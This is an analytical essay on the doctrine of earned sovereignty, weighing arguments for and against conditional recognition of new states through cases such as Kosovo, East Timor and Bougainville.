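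In Kosovo, UNMIK handed over all control of transport but almost none of foreign affairs. Hooper and Williams explain that UNMIK feared transferring everything too soon would make Kosovo independent in practice before anyone had negotiated its status. This is a weakness in the scheme, because each new power brings a territory closer to independence. A parent state that opposes independence therefore has a reason to slow the transfers, however well the territory uses the powers it already has.

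Recognition is also harder to divide than the functions of government. A territory can run its own schools, taxes and police and still be unable to join the United Nations. Dividing the functions lets the parties postpone their dispute over statehood, which can save lives, but if the territory still wants independence at the end, other governments must decide whether to recognise it.

### The nine cases

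Hooper and Williams, and later Williams and Jannotti Pecci, illustrated the doctrine with nine cases. Seven rested on agreements or UN resolutions already in force or under way, and two, Western Sahara and the Palestinian Roadmap, were proposals. The table follows their descriptions from 2003 and 2004 and omits later events.

| Case | Shared sovereignty | Institution building | Final status | Optional elements |
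|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | With the UN, with NATO providing security | UN builds nearly all institutions | Negotiated settlement, no date | Phased; conditional |
| East Timor | With the UN, for about two and a half years | UN builds nearly all institutions | Independence, after a referendum in 1999 rejected autonomy | Conditional; constrained by a UN follow-up mission |
| Bougainville | With Papua New Guinea | Its own constitution and government | Referendum after 10 to 15 years | Phased; conditional |
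| Northern Ireland | With the United Kingdom | New assembly and cross-border councils | Referendum on joining Ireland if a majority seems likely to want it | Phased; conditional |
| Serbia and Montenegro | Between the two republics and a weak union | Montenegro had built much of its own already | Referendum after three years | None |
| Western Sahara (proposed) | With Morocco, which keeps foreign relations | Assembly, chief executive and supreme court, with UN help | Referendum after four to five years | Fixed dates, no conditions |
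| Sudan | Between the government and the south | Power-sharing, with a southern veto over some decisions | Referendum in the south after six years | Fixed dates, no conditions |
| Bosnia | With an international High Representative and a NATO-led force | Foreign organisations run elections and train police | Already independent | Constrained; conditional in practice |
| Palestinian Roadmap (proposed) | Palestinian Authority gains powers in stages under foreign monitoring | Constitution, prime minister, reformed security services | Provisional borders first, then a permanent agreement | Phased; conditional |

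The categories are not sharply defined. Williams and Jannotti Pecci leave Sudan and Western Sahara out of their list of phased cases, but later describe both as phased agreements that lacked conditions.

The conditions also varied widely. In Northern Ireland, the main condition was that the Irish Republican Army disarm, and London could take powers back by suspending the assembly. Bougainville had to dispose of its weapons and meet standards of good government. East Timor's conditions were mostly procedural. It had to hold a national consultation, elect an assembly, write a constitution and form a government, and it could do all of this without governing especially well. In southern Sudan, the referendum was due after six years regardless of how the south's leaders behaved.

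### The argument for delay

Hooper and Williams begin their case for delaying recognition with Yugoslavia. In 1991, Western governments could recognise Croatia and Bosnia and expect violence from their Serb minorities, or they could defend Yugoslavia's borders, which would encourage the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, to drive non-Serbs out of large areas. The more common criticism is that recognition came too early, but Hooper and Williams blame these governments for waiting too long and then recognising both republics without preparing for the consequences. They think the wars might have been avoided if foreign governments had separated the republics from Yugoslavia slowly, with protection for Serbs and time to build democratic institutions.

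They argue that a staged process gives both sides time to calm down. Each can suspend the violence without giving up its final aim, and voters can decide on independence years after the war instead of during it. The process also gives the territory time to create a government worth recognising. In East Timor, the Indonesian army and its militias had wrecked about 80 per cent of the infrastructure by the time the UN took over.

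Such a period also gives the territory a record. A minority that fears the new state, or a neighbour that fears for its borders, can see how the territory's leaders behave while somebody can still overrule them. The group's 1998 proposal for Kosovo addressed these fears. According to *Earned Sovereignty* (Williams, 2003), Kosovo would have had to protect its minorities, respect the borders of Macedonia and Albania, give up any idea of joining Albania, and accept the borders that Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution gave it. After three to five years, its people could have voted to seek recognition, and most of these obligations would have continued after independence.

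Parts of this plan appeared in the Rambouillet Accords, the draft settlement that Milošević rejected before NATO's bombing in 1999. Under the Accords, an international meeting would have been held after three years to find a way to settle Kosovo's status. It would have considered what the people wanted and whether Kosovo's Albanians had built democratic institutions and protected minorities. A bad record might have weakened their case, but the meeting would still have taken place.

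Williams and Jannotti Pecci also value conditions as leverage, calling them "a highly effective means" of influencing how a territory behaves. They cite the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, which argued that keeping Kosovo's Albanians on probation would give them a strong incentive to behave responsibly.

The Yugoslav example supports only part of this argument. Croatia had been at war for about half a year when the European Community recognised it in January 1992, so recognition did not start that war. A slow separation would have required Milošević to hold back for several years, or foreign troops to make him. If the Croatian government had treated Serbs better, it might have reassured some of them, but it would not have disarmed the Yugoslav army. The example seems to show that foreign governments should prepare for a separation and protect people during it,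 but it is much less clear whether they should also put the new state on probation.

Williams and Jannotti Pecci acknowledge some of the risks. A staged process may create an expectation of independence that nobody can reverse, as they thought had happened in Northern Ireland, southern Sudan and Montenegro. Local leaders may do the minimum to meet the conditions. Or the conditions may be so hard to meet that the territory never completes the process and tensions get worse, which they thought was partly true of Kosovo. They hoped to manage these risks through careful drafting and the good faith of the foreign governments involved. But several of the UN's standards for Kosovo depended on Serbs taking part in its institutions, and careful drafting could not have made Belgrade let them.

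### Use and success

Hooper and Williams chose agreements that contained all three core elements. They deliberately included failures because, they argued, an agreement's success also depends on outside factors such as political will. This is a sensible way to define a practice, but it cannot show that the practice works. To show that, they would have needed to compare these conflicts with similar ones that negotiators had handled differently, and to decide beforehand what would count as success.

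There were also very few outcomes to judge. In 2004, two of the nine cases were still proposals, Bosnia had been a state before its supervision began, and five others had not reached a decision on final status. Only East Timor had gone through the process and become independent, and its people had already rejected autonomy within Indonesia by referendum before the UN administration began. The benchmarks it met afterwards affected when it became independent far more than whether it did. Therefore, no territory on the list had clearly won recognition by governing well when other states would otherwise have refused it.

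The definition is also too broad. Kirschner, who sat on the advisory council of Williams's group, also counts the 2005 settlement in Aceh, a province of Indonesia, as a case, and allows the parties to decide final status before, in or after a peace agreement. If the parties can decide status at the start, and can also leave out conditions, almost any negotiated move to self-government would qualify, and it is hard to say what the territory has earned.

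Williams had served on delegations at the Dayton talks on Bosnia, at Rambouillet, and in the negotiations between Serbia and Montenegro, so some of the practice he described was partly his own work. He knew the details better than most scholars could, but he also had a reason to see a successful method in that work.

### A larger ambition in 2015 and 2016

Williams later came to see earned sovereignty as a general policy. The subtitle of Williams, Avoryie and Armstrong (2015), *Earned Sovereignty Revisited*, proposes a "strategic framework" for managing conflicts over self-determination. In March 2016, Williams recommended such a framework to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. His testimony, Williams (2016), *Creating a Strategic Framework for Addressing the Conflict between Sovereignty and Self-Determination*, keeps the same six elements but gives them a much larger role.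 In 2003, he and Hooper had said they wanted to explore existing practice, not argue for a new approach. Now he called it "imperative" that the United States give up its exclusive emphasis on existing borders and adopt earned sovereignty.

He also extended the doctrine from wars to peaceful disputes in Western Europe, where he suggested a region could share sovereignty with both its parent state and the European Union. He added that benchmarks should be fair to the parent state as well as to the territory. He still listed Sudan's peace agreement among the doctrine's foundations, although South Sudan had been in a civil war since 2013.

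His European examples fit the doctrine poorly. Scotland and Catalonia already had elected governments and working public services, so neither needed a long transition to learn how to govern. Scotland held a referendum in 2014 because the British government agreed to it, and voters rejected independence by 10.6 percentage points. Catalonia's leaders also wanted a binding vote that year, but held a non-binding one after the Spanish government went to court to block it. The two regions had different prospects because their parent states took different positions, and better government in Catalonia would probably not have changed the Spanish government's position.

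### Scharf's legal argument

The doctrine also needs a legal basis, especially where the parent state objects. In *Earned Sovereignty*, Scharf (2003) tries to reconcile self-determination and humanitarian intervention with sovereignty and territorial integrity. He makes one argument about what sovereignty is and another about when a people may secede.

Scharf argues that sovereignty is a matter of degree and that few states have ever been fully sovereign. The states of the German Empire could send and receive diplomats before the First World War. India and the Philippines were founding members of the United Nations before they became independent. Micronesia, Palau and the Marshall Islands are also members, although the United States controls their security policy. West Germany existed for six years while the Allies controlled its foreign affairs. Scharf reasons that if international law can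 accommodate all of these, it can accommodate a territory that is more than a province and less than a state.

These examples show that a place can take part in international life without full independence, but most of them had the consent of the power above them. Micronesia, for instance, joined the United Nations with American agreement. Kosovo, by contrast, was acquiring the powers of a state while Serbia opposed its becoming one. A flexible idea of sovereignty makes an intermediate status possible, but it does not oblige a parent state to accept it.

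For that, Scharf turns to remedial secession, the right of a gravely abused people to leave. He describes it as an emerging idea, and its legal status is uncertain. Lawyers who defend it often cite a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration that protects the territorial integrity of states whose governments represent the whole people without distinction of race, creed or colour. They infer that a state can lose this protection if its government excludes and persecutes part of its people. The Supreme Court of Canada considered the question in a 1998 case about Quebec and found it unclear whether such a right had become established law.

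Relying on remedial secession gives "earned" two meanings. Williams and Jannotti Pecci say the 1998 proposal assumed that Kosovo's people had already earned some sovereignty through the abuses they had suffered, and would earn the rest by governing well. On this view, abuse by the parent state entitles a people to begin the process, and their leaders' conduct determines whether they complete it. A territory whose parent state has treated it decently could not begin on these grounds, however well it governed, and would need the parent state's consent.

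### Buchanan's moral argument

Allen Buchanan defends conditions on recognition for moral reasons that do not depend on peace negotiations. Recognition gives a new state rights to control its territory, make treaties and be free from outside interference. He argues that a government that recognises a murderous regime helps to protect it and so becomes an accomplice to its injustice. He would therefore make recognition depend on minimal justice. Because recognition is valuable, he also expects this rule to give would-be states a reason to behave better.

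This standard is deliberately low. A new state would have to protect the most basic human rights of everyone it governed, but it would not have to be prosperous or well run. Unlike earned sovereignty, Buchanan's argument does not require a period of shared powers. If a territory already met the standard, there would be no reason to make it spend several years proving that again.

The European Community tried something similar in December 1991, in guidelines that Hooper and Williams regard as the origin of conditional sovereignty. To be recognised, new states in Eastern Europe had to respect democracy, human rights and the rule of law, guarantee minority rights, accept existing frontiers, keep to disarmament agreements, and settle disputes peacefully. But Williams recalled in his 2016 testimony that Germany recognised Slovenia and Croatia unconditionally, and that many other members then followed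 to preserve a common position, despite their own objections. Governments that agree on a moral test still have to apply it together, because otherwise a territory can wait for one of them to recognise it without conditions.

Buchanan also separates two questions that the 1998 proposal for Kosovo had combined. The first is whether a group may secede without its parent state's consent. He would generally allow this only as a remedy for serious injustice, such as massive human rights violations or an unjust annexation. The second is whether the new state deserves recognition, which depends on how it behaves. On his view, a region of a just state could govern itself admirably for decades without gaining any right to secede.

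## The case that statehood is a right and not a reward

Buchanan denies that good government creates a right to secede. Many defenders of self-determination argue that a people with a right to independence does not lose it because its government is weak, and that nobody may make it pass a test before using that right. Adults, similarly, do not have to show that they will vote wisely before they get a ballot. These defenders distrust such tests partly because European states once set one for much of the world.

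### The standard of civilisation

In the nineteenth century, European lawyers and diplomats treated only "civilised" states as full members of international society. They never agreed on a single written definition of "civilised", but the main requirements were fairly constant. A government had to protect the lives, property and trade of foreigners, run courts that Europeans trusted, keep up diplomatic relations and observe the laws of war. It also had to give up customs that Europeans thought barbaric, such as polygamy. In 1883, the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples, and argued that civilised states owed full political recognition only to one another.

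A country that failed the test lost part of its sovereignty. Western consuls tried their own citizens in China, Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire, regardless of local law. Japan rewrote its legal codes largely to end this practice, and in 1894 Britain agreed to close its consular courts there in 1899. China, which was weaker, had to accept British and American courts until 1943. The Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzō wrote in 1906 that Westerners had called Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and called it civilised once it began killing on the battlefields of Manchuria.

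The states that judged others by this standard profited when those others failed, and they applied it as it suited them. In 1884 and 1885 they recognised King Leopold II's Congo, which became notorious for forced labour and mutilation. After the First World War the League of Nations kept a milder form of the standard. Its Covenant placed former German and Ottoman territories under the rule of more "advanced" nations because the peoples living there were supposedly not yet able to stand by themselves.

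### Resolution 1514 and its limits

The UN General Assembly rejected this reasoning on 14 December 1960, when it adopted Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples. The vote was 89 to none, and Britain, France, Belgium and Portugal were among the nine states that abstained. The resolution's third paragraph states that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

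The members who voted for this knew what lack of preparation could do. In 1955 a Belgian academic, Jef van Bilsen, had caused a scandal in Brussels by proposing to prepare the Congo for independence over thirty years, which most Belgian officials thought far too fast. Belgium left after five years. The new state had a few dozen university graduates at most, and its army mutinied within a week. Belgium had governed the colony for half a century and had decided how many Congolese went to university, so this lack of preparation is weak support for van Bilsen's longer timetable. A ruler that controls a people's preparation and also judges whether they are ready can keep them unready indefinitely.

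General Assembly resolutions do not usually bind states, but this one carries more weight because the International Court of Justice, in its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands, treated it as declaring the customary law of self-determination. Both the opinion and the resolution concerned colonies, however. The resolution's sixth paragraph condemns attempts to disrupt a country's territorial integrity, and a companion resolution passed the next day presumed that a non-self-governing territory was geographically separate from the country that ruled it. East Timor met that description and was on the UN's list of such territories, but Kosovo, which adjoins the rest of Serbia, was never listed. Knoll points out in *Legitimacy and UN-Administration of Territory* that the UN mission in East Timor could therefore appeal to the obligations of trusteeship, unlike UNMIK in Kosovo.

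Bernhard Knoll, the most persistent legal critic of "standards before status", is a lawyer who worked for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in Bosnia and in Kosovo, where its mission was part of UNMIK. In *The Kosovo Status Process and the Prospect of Sovereignty*, Knoll (2009) considers how self-determination might apply beyond colonies. He cites Crawford's view that it also applies to a distinct territory whose inhabitants have been arbitrarily excluded from the government of their state, because such a territory has in effect become non-self-governing. Kosovo's Albanians in the 1990s fit this description well. If self-determination covers them, it is hard to see why the ban on using unpreparedness as a pretext for delaying independence would not cover them too.

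But states have not accepted this extension as law. Knoll himself notes, following Crawford, that no state formed outside the colonial context since 1945 had joined the United Nations without some accommodation with its predecessor. Resolution 1244 also left open whether Kosovo's people were entitled to a state. Under the third paragraph of Resolution 1514, governments should not delay an independence that is due, but the paragraph cannot settle whether independence is due, and Serbia denied that it was.

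### An examiner with no end date

Critics of the Kosovo policy therefore relied less on legal right than on how the test worked in practice. Knoll (2005), in *From Benchmarking to Final Status?*, objected to an administration that measured local institutions against "imported 'standards'" while the territory's future remained undecided. *Pitting Democratic Standards against Sovereign Rights*, a 2003 article, went further and found the charge of neo-colonialism "by no means farfetched", because Steiner could overrule anyone Kosovo's voters had elected.

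The comparison with the nineteenth century is only partly fair. UNMIK did not want to keep Kosovo, and its standards protected local minorities more than foreign merchants. But it did judge Kosovo's government on matters that UNMIK itself controlled. UNMIK had kept authority over policing, foreign relations, the administration of public enterprises, the protection of minority rights, and the appointment of judges and prosecutors. Yet the number of Serb judges counted toward the standard on the rule of law. An American diplomat told IWPR's *Special Report* in 2005 that it was unfair to hold Kosovo's Albanians responsible for things they could not control. Knoll adds that nobody set benchmarks for UNMIK's own performance.

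He also thinks that such a mission undermines itself. A foreign administration cannot claim that the people elected it, so it justifies its power by promising to build institutions that can replace it. As those institutions become more stable and representative, its reasons for keeping power become less convincing. If it replies that local leaders are still too corrupt or incompetent to take over, it discredits the institutions it built, which are its main achievement. Officials and local politicians then fail to address each other's concerns, because the officials are worried about how well Kosovo governs itself and the politicians about how much of it they are allowed to govern.

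In July 2004, Kosovo's assembly approved amendments that would have given it new powers over international relations, public security, justice and energy. UNMIK answered that the assembly had no authority to rewrite the constitutional framework. The speaker, Nexhat Daci, had already complained that UNMIK could not set priorities for members who answered to their own voters. In 2002, UNMIK had angered the assembly over 2,500 hectares of pasture that Kosovo residents claimed but Yugoslavia had signed over to Macedonia in a border agreement. UNMIK first treated the agreement as irrelevant to its work, but Steiner then announced that Kosovo must respect it. People in Kosovo could see that their temporary government also worked for the Security Council and put the Council first.

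UNMIK had a good answer on the amendments. By Knoll's own account, they would have harmed the interests of minorities, and the assembly passed them less than four months after the riots. Kosovo's leaders could also have met some standards without new powers. They could have condemned attacks on Serbs promptly and kept nationalist murals out of the assembly's foyer. IWPR reports that they put up such murals in 2004, which predictably led to a Serb boycott.

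Knoll blames such quarrels on the open-ended mandate rather than on foreign administration in general, and a government can fix that by setting a date without giving up standards. Williams and Jannotti Pecci, who supported earned sovereignty, had a similar complaint. They thought the UN had derailed it in Kosovo by hesitating to hand over authority and to open a process on status. The International Crisis Group's *Kosovo Roadmap (II)* (2002) had already proposed a compromise in which Kosovo's progress on benchmarks could affect when an agreed status took effect, but should neither delay the decision nor determine whether Kosovo became independent. This would have kept most of the standards and removed the open-endedness that Knoll most disliked.

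### Investment, and the roof without foundations

Knoll also believes the policy kept the conflict frozen instead of resolving it. Leaving status open turned ordinary municipal business into a dispute about sovereignty. The Wilson Center's *Building Local Democracy under Conditions of Uncertainty in Kosovo* gives the examples of which flag to fly over public buildings and whether to keep staff hired under Belgrade's rule after 1990.

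The economy suffered in the same way. According to IWPR, lawyers argued for eighteen months over whether the UN could sell state enterprises in a territory whose ownership was in dispute. When the agency in charge of some 500 of them finally began to sell, Belgrade challenged each sale, and the special court chamber meant to resolve these disputes issued one decision in two years. After someone sued the agency in New York, its officials feared personal liability and stopped all sales, saying they could not continue until Kosovo's status was settled. The enterprises held about half of Kosovo's real estate and included the electricity utilities, so investors faced power cuts as well as doubtful titles. A working economy was one of the eight standards, so Kosovo was falling short of them partly because it had not yet been allowed to discuss its status.

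But the sales resumed after eight months, and by the end of 2005 UNMIK reported that privatisation was moving fast, although Kosovo's status was still unsettled. The European Stability Initiative's *The Ottoman Dilemma* had argued that the UN could not put off difficult property questions until status was settled, and that creating a working property system was part of its duty as trustee. Uncertain status made reform slower and riskier and probably kept foreign companies away, but it also gave cautious officials an excuse to delay.

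Vuk Drašković, the foreign minister of Serbia and Montenegro, defended the order of the policy by asking why anyone would hurry to put a roof (status) on Kosovo's common house before laying the foundations (standards). He also compared the Albanians to students who demanded a diploma before they had started to study. Steiner had made much the same point in 2002, after Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister and Balkan envoy, warned that deferring status could cause instability. Steiner replied that nobody could usefully consider status until Kosovo could run itself without extensive outside help.

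The comparison is plainly right in part, since statehood alone will not give a territory honest police or courts. But it assumes that people can build institutions without knowing what status their territory will have, which Eide had denied. It also assumes that good government would earn independence, which Drašković's own government would have refused however well Kosovo was run. Knoll reports that Drašković promised Kosovo "more than autonomy, less than independence", and Serbia's parliament resolved in November 2005 that nobody could change the country's borders against its will.

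The United Nations could not promise statehood either. Kosovo might have met all eight standards and still faced a veto in the Security Council. Yet diplomats kept telling Kosovo's leaders that they had to "earn" their objective. Knoll, who had access to officials in the status talks, writes that the diplomats knew the standards would not decide the outcome. He concludes that they did not say this in good faith. Supporters of earned sovereignty should find this as troubling as Knoll does, because the doctrine depends on people believing that the reward is real.

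### Higher marks than existing states

The governments that set standards for Kosovo did not apply them to one another. *Pitting Democratic Standards against Sovereign Rights* observes that many recognised states depend on outside help or fail the democratic tests that Kosovo faced. It adds that East Timor, where political, social and economic conditions were far worse, would never have become independent if the same argument had applied there. The article attributes the delay largely to fear that Kosovo's independence would unsettle Bosnia, Macedonia and the union of Serbia and Montenegro. If that is correct, some governments were using unpreparedness as the kind of pretext that Resolution 1514 forbids.

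One reply is that recognising a new state is a decision, and governments are responsible for its foreseeable results. They cannot easily abolish an oppressive state that already exists, but they can decline to place a frightened minority under a new one. This justifies some test, but not one with 109 goals. Holding new states to a standard that existing states don't have to meet is much easier to defend if the standard is as low as Buchanan's.

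### Standards that an opponent can block

Belgrade could make Kosovo do worse on the standards, which gave critics another argument against the test. Serb representatives refused to join the working groups on the standards, and IWPR explains that people in the Serb enclaves had little reason to deal with Pristina because Belgrade funded the enclaves.

Belgrade was not solely to blame, however. In a poll published in December 2004, a third of respondents in Kosovo said refugees had no right to return. An Orthodox priest in Kamenica told IWPR that during the riots the police had shone their spotlights on Serb property to show the mob where to go. A family that stayed away from such a place was not necessarily obstructing anything.

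The International Crisis Group combined the two concerns in its January 2005 report, *Toward Final Status*. It wanted progress to depend above all on how Kosovo treated its minorities, but also wanted governments to tell Belgrade that the process would go ahead with or without Serbia.

### Violence, and the minority's leverage

Bildt had opposed deferring a decision on Kosovo's status, but the riots changed his mind about the timing. In April 2004 he told European Voice (2004) that taking up status now "would amount to rewarding violence, giving in to ethnic cleansing". He wanted Albanian leaders to make Kosovo's towns and villages safe first, and not to express their multi-ethnic principles only in after-dinner speeches to foreign visitors.

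A believer in statehood as a right can answer that a people does not forfeit it because some of its members riot. Most of Kosovo's Albanians had attacked nobody. Delay could also reward violence, since anyone who wanted to stop the talks would only have to provoke a riot. Bildt's argument supports a pause, together with arrests and rebuilding, better than it supports returning to a policy with no date. It does count against opening talks that same month, because people would have concluded that rioting had brought them about.

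Another objection is that independence would end much of the leverage minorities had. While Kosovo still needed something from foreign governments, its Serbs could complain to those governments, which Pristina had to please. Minorities therefore had reason to want protection before independence.

The International Crisis Group proposed including the protection in the terms of independence, as Ahtisaari's plan later did. Some judges in Kosovo's higher courts would be international appointees, and a foreign mission would report any backsliding. Knoll saw that constitutional guarantees can reassure a minority and make it less likely to resist the new state. But he worried that foreign governments were deciding the limits of a people's constitution before that people had freely formed a state, which is hard to reconcile with self-determination.

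Such guarantees have also failed before. The victors of the First World War made Poland sign a treaty protecting its minorities. In 1934 Poland stopped cooperating with the League of Nations' efforts to supervise the treaty, complaining that the great powers had accepted no such duty. Delaying statehood is not a reliable safeguard either. Kosovo had been under UN rule, with NATO troops present, for nearly five years when the riots broke out.

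## The case that good government gives no claim to recognition

Earned sovereignty can allow a territory to leave its parent state without permission because its leaders have governed well, and the right to statehood can allow it because its people were entitled to go. Serbia, Russia, the African Union and many states with separatist regions reject both arguments. They hold that the territory belongs to the parent state and that good government cannot transfer it without that state's consent.

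This view still allows borders to change when the existing state agrees. Eritrea became independent in 1993 after Ethiopia's new government accepted a referendum there. South Sudan joined the United Nations within a week of its independence in 2011, and the African Union soon afterwards, because Sudan had agreed in 2005 to let the south leave if it voted to.

### Why governments defend existing borders

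African governments have the most practical reason for this position. Colonial officials drew borders through hundreds of ethnic groups, so a rule that let one group redraw them would give many others the same claim. In 1964 members of the Organisation of African Unity, the African Union's predecessor, pledged to respect the borders they had at independence. When the International Court of Justice settled a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali in 1986, it said the purpose of keeping colonial borders was to prevent "fratricidal struggles".

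The pledge is probably one reason African states have fought few wars to take land from one another, although Somalia's invasion of Ethiopia in 1977 was a serious exception. But fixed borders do much less to protect people from their own government than to protect a state from its neighbours. Civil wars have been common in Africa, and some of the worst were fought over secession.

Rewarding good government could also encourage parent states to prevent it. If a region could earn independence by running its schools, police and taxes well, a central government that wanted to keep the region would have a reason to refuse it autonomy, or to make sure that autonomy failed. Buchanan makes a similar objection to theories that would let any well-organised territorial majority secede. The regions most able to pass such a test would often be rich, and their departure would leave the rest of the country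 poorer.

This objection is much stronger against the version of earned sovereignty that Williams later extended to peaceful regions of Western Europe than against Buchanan's own position. Under Buchanan's position, a government can keep its territory by treating people decently, regardless of how much autonomy it grants.

Sceptics also distrust the governments that would judge a territory's record. Five of the six Contact Group governments had taken part in NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, so Serbia could hardly regard them as neutral judges of Kosovo. Russia, the sixth, rejected Kosovo's independence in February 2008 but six months later recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia where it had troops. In 2014 Crimea's parliament cited Kosovo when it declared independence from Ukraine, days before Russia annexed the peninsula.

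These examples are a good reason not to let any government that favors a separatist movement certify it as fit for statehood. But if an outside government's interest in a territory makes it a bad judge, the same should be true of a parent state that wants to keep the territory's copper or votes.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

At Serbia's request, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice in October 2008 whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". Thirty-six UN members filed written statements, according to the court's *Accordance with international law of the unilateral declaration of independence*. On 22 July 2010, the judges answered by ten votes to four that the declaration "did not violate any applicable rule of international law". Many people had expected a mixed ruling with some comfort for Serbia,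 according to USIP's *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on Kosovo*.

The Court first looked for a general ban on declarations of independence and found none. Serbia's supporters relied on territorial integrity, but the judges held that this principle governs relations between states, so a group inside a state does not breach it by declaring independence. The Security Council had condemned some earlier declarations, including those of Southern Rhodesia and northern Cyprus, but the Court held that it did so because of the unlawful force or other grave violations that accompanied them.

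The Court then considered Resolution 1244, which had put Kosovo under UN administration. The judges found that the Security Council had created an interim arrangement without deciding Kosovo's final status or forbidding its leaders to declare independence. UNMIK's rules gave the Provisional Institutions no power over foreign relations or statehood, but the Court found that these rules did not bind the people who signed the declaration, because they had acted as representatives of Kosovo's people, outside the UN's framework.

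That last step is the least convincing. In its question, the General Assembly had attributed the declaration to the Provisional Institutions, and the signatories had met as Kosovo's assembly. The Court's vice-president, Peter Tomka, voted against the opinion and criticised this reasoning in particular.

The Court did not decide whether Kosovo was a state, whether other governments had acted lawfully in recognising it, or whether international law gives any people outside the colonial context a right to secede. It pointed out that an act that breaks no rule is not necessarily the exercise of a right. In most countries, a person can legally claim to be the rightful king, but the claim does not make them king.

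Both sides could therefore tolerate the opinion, which was not binding. Kosovo's diplomats still cite it when they ask for recognition. Serbia responded with a draft General Assembly resolution stating that unilateral secession "cannot be an acceptable way of resolving territorial issues" (quoted in PILA's *International*, 2010). In September, Serbia dropped that wording and agreed with the European Union on a text that welcomed talks between Belgrade and Pristina. The opinion helped supporters and opponents of earned sovereignty little, because the Court's reasoning did not depend on how well Kosovo's leaders had governed.

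### Who recognises Kosovo

Kosovo's government and independent observers give different totals for the states that recognise Kosovo. When Syria recognised it in October 2025, President Vjosa Osmani put the number at 120, according to Европейская правда's *Независимость Косово признала Сирия* (2025). A stricter count at the end of that year found that at least 110 of the 193 UN members, or 57 per cent, recognised it. Kenya, Sudan and the Bahamas also recognised Kosovo in 2025. Berisha (2026) reported in *Politika e Jashtme*, for a Kosovo broadcaster, that no other state had followed by late 2026.

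Disputed withdrawals explain most of the gap. Serbia has lobbied governments to withdraw their recognition of Kosovo and has announced a series of withdrawals, several of which Kosovo denies. In January 2019 Serbia's foreign ministry claimed that Palau had withdrawn. Kosovo rejected the claim, and in 2022 Palau's foreign minister met Osmani and reaffirmed relations. Serbia made the same claim about Sierra Leone in 2020, but in 2025 the presidents of Kosovo and Sierra Leone invited each other to visit. Suriname's position is less clear, because its foreign minister discussed closer cooperation with Kosovo in 2022 but expressed support for Serbia in Belgrade the next year.

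The Montevideo Convention makes recognition irrevocable, but few of these states are parties to it, and no court has ruled on the withdrawals. Serbia won announcements of withdrawal by lobbying, and there is little sign that any followed a decline in Kosovo's standards of government.

Russia and China refuse to recognise Kosovo and can veto its admission to the United Nations. Within the European Union, Spain, Cyprus, Greece, Romania and Slovakia also refuse. All five cite respect for international law, according to Albeu's *The five EU countries that do not recognize Kosovo*, but most also have a domestic reason. Spain has separatist movements in Catalonia and the Basque Country. Cyprus has lost control of its north to a breakaway state that only Turkey recognises. Greece supports Cyprus and has long been close to Serbia. Romania and Slovakia have large Hungarian minorities, and many politicians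 there worry about claims to territorial autonomy.

Kosovo cannot remove these reasons by governing better. It could eliminate corruption and give its Serbs every right they ask for, and Cyprus would still fear that recognizing it would strengthen the Turkish Cypriots' case.

Ukraine had also not recognised Kosovo by the time Syria did, despite Kosovo's unusual generosity. LB.ua's *Не можна порівнювати Косово і Крим* (2026) describes how Kosovo sent Ukraine military equipment and ammunition, helped train its soldiers, and imposed sanctions on Russia. A government fighting to recover its own territory has an obvious reason not to endorse a secession, even by a friend.

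Some states that refuse to recognise Kosovo still cooperate with it on practical matters. Spain has accepted Kosovo's passports since January 2024, and its foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, promises not to obstruct Kosovo's path to the EU. Albares specified that accepting the passports did not mean recognising Kosovo's sovereignty, so the international relations professor Enver Bytyçi is too generous when he calls this de facto recognition in Albeu's *Bytyçi*. Still, a government that issues reliable passports and controls its border is easier to deal with, so competence may win a territory some of the benefits of statehood while its status is in dispute.

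### The "unique case" argument

Governments that recognised Kosovo knew that other separatists were watching, and most of them insisted that their recognition set no precedent. Ahtisaari had called Kosovo "a unique case that demands a unique solution", and the declaration of independence also described it as a special case. In February 2008 the US Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, cited the violent break-up of Yugoslavia, the ethnic cleansing of Kosovo's Albanians and the long period of UN administration, and said that this combination existed nowhere else.

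Rice's list of reasons does not include good government. Two of them concern what happened to Kosovo before the United Nations arrived, and the third is that the UN then stayed for years. They give a territory hoping to repeat Kosovo's success no guidance on how to run its courts or protect its minorities.

The argument is an even stronger objection to earned sovereignty as a general rule. The promise of statehood can influence leaders elsewhere only if they believe their territories could follow Kosovo, but Kosovo's supporters were telling them, and assuring their parent states, that its case would never be repeated.

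Supporters could reply that "unique" was diplomatic language for a very demanding rule. Perhaps any people that had suffered mass expulsion, lived for years under UN administration and exhausted negotiations would have the same claim. That would be a more honest position, because every case is unique if described in enough detail. But the rule would still rest mainly on the abuse a people had suffered, and few governments have been willing to state it openly.

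### Bougainville's agreement

Papua New Guinea has used similar language about Bougainville, a group of islands with some 300,000 to 350,000 people, about 1,000 kilometres east of the mainland. The Autonomous Bougainville Government's *Melanesian Agreement between the Governments of Papua New Guinea and Bougainville* (2025) describes Bougainville's situation as "unique in Papua New Guinea". Bougainville is the best current test of earned sovereignty, because its people agreed to conditions, waited almost two decades for a vote, and then asked Papua New Guinea for its consent.

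Bougainville first declared independence in 1975, shortly before Papua New Guinea became independent from Australia, but no state recognised it. In the late 1980s, anger over pollution and the small local share of profits from the huge Panguna copper mine grew into a civil war. Estimates of the dead range from about 15,000 to 20,000. The fighting ended in 1998, and the two sides signed the Bougainville Peace Agreement on 30 August 2001.

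The agreement provided for an autonomous government, a plan for disposing of weapons, and a referendum that had to offer independence as a choice. The vote would take place between ten and fifteen years after the first autonomous government was elected. The parties would choose a date within that window, taking account of weapons disposal and "standards of good governance", according to the summary in the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 October 2001 from the Secretary-General* (2001). The national parliament would make the final decision on the result. Papua New Guinea had refused to accept a binding referendum, and the Autonomous Bougainville Government's *Joint Key Messages* (2016) presents parliament's final say as one of the compromises that made peace possible.

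Good government could therefore affect when Bougainville voted, but nobody promised that it would bring independence. The fixed window did stop the national government from using the conditions to delay the vote indefinitely, and so avoided the worst fault of "standards before status".

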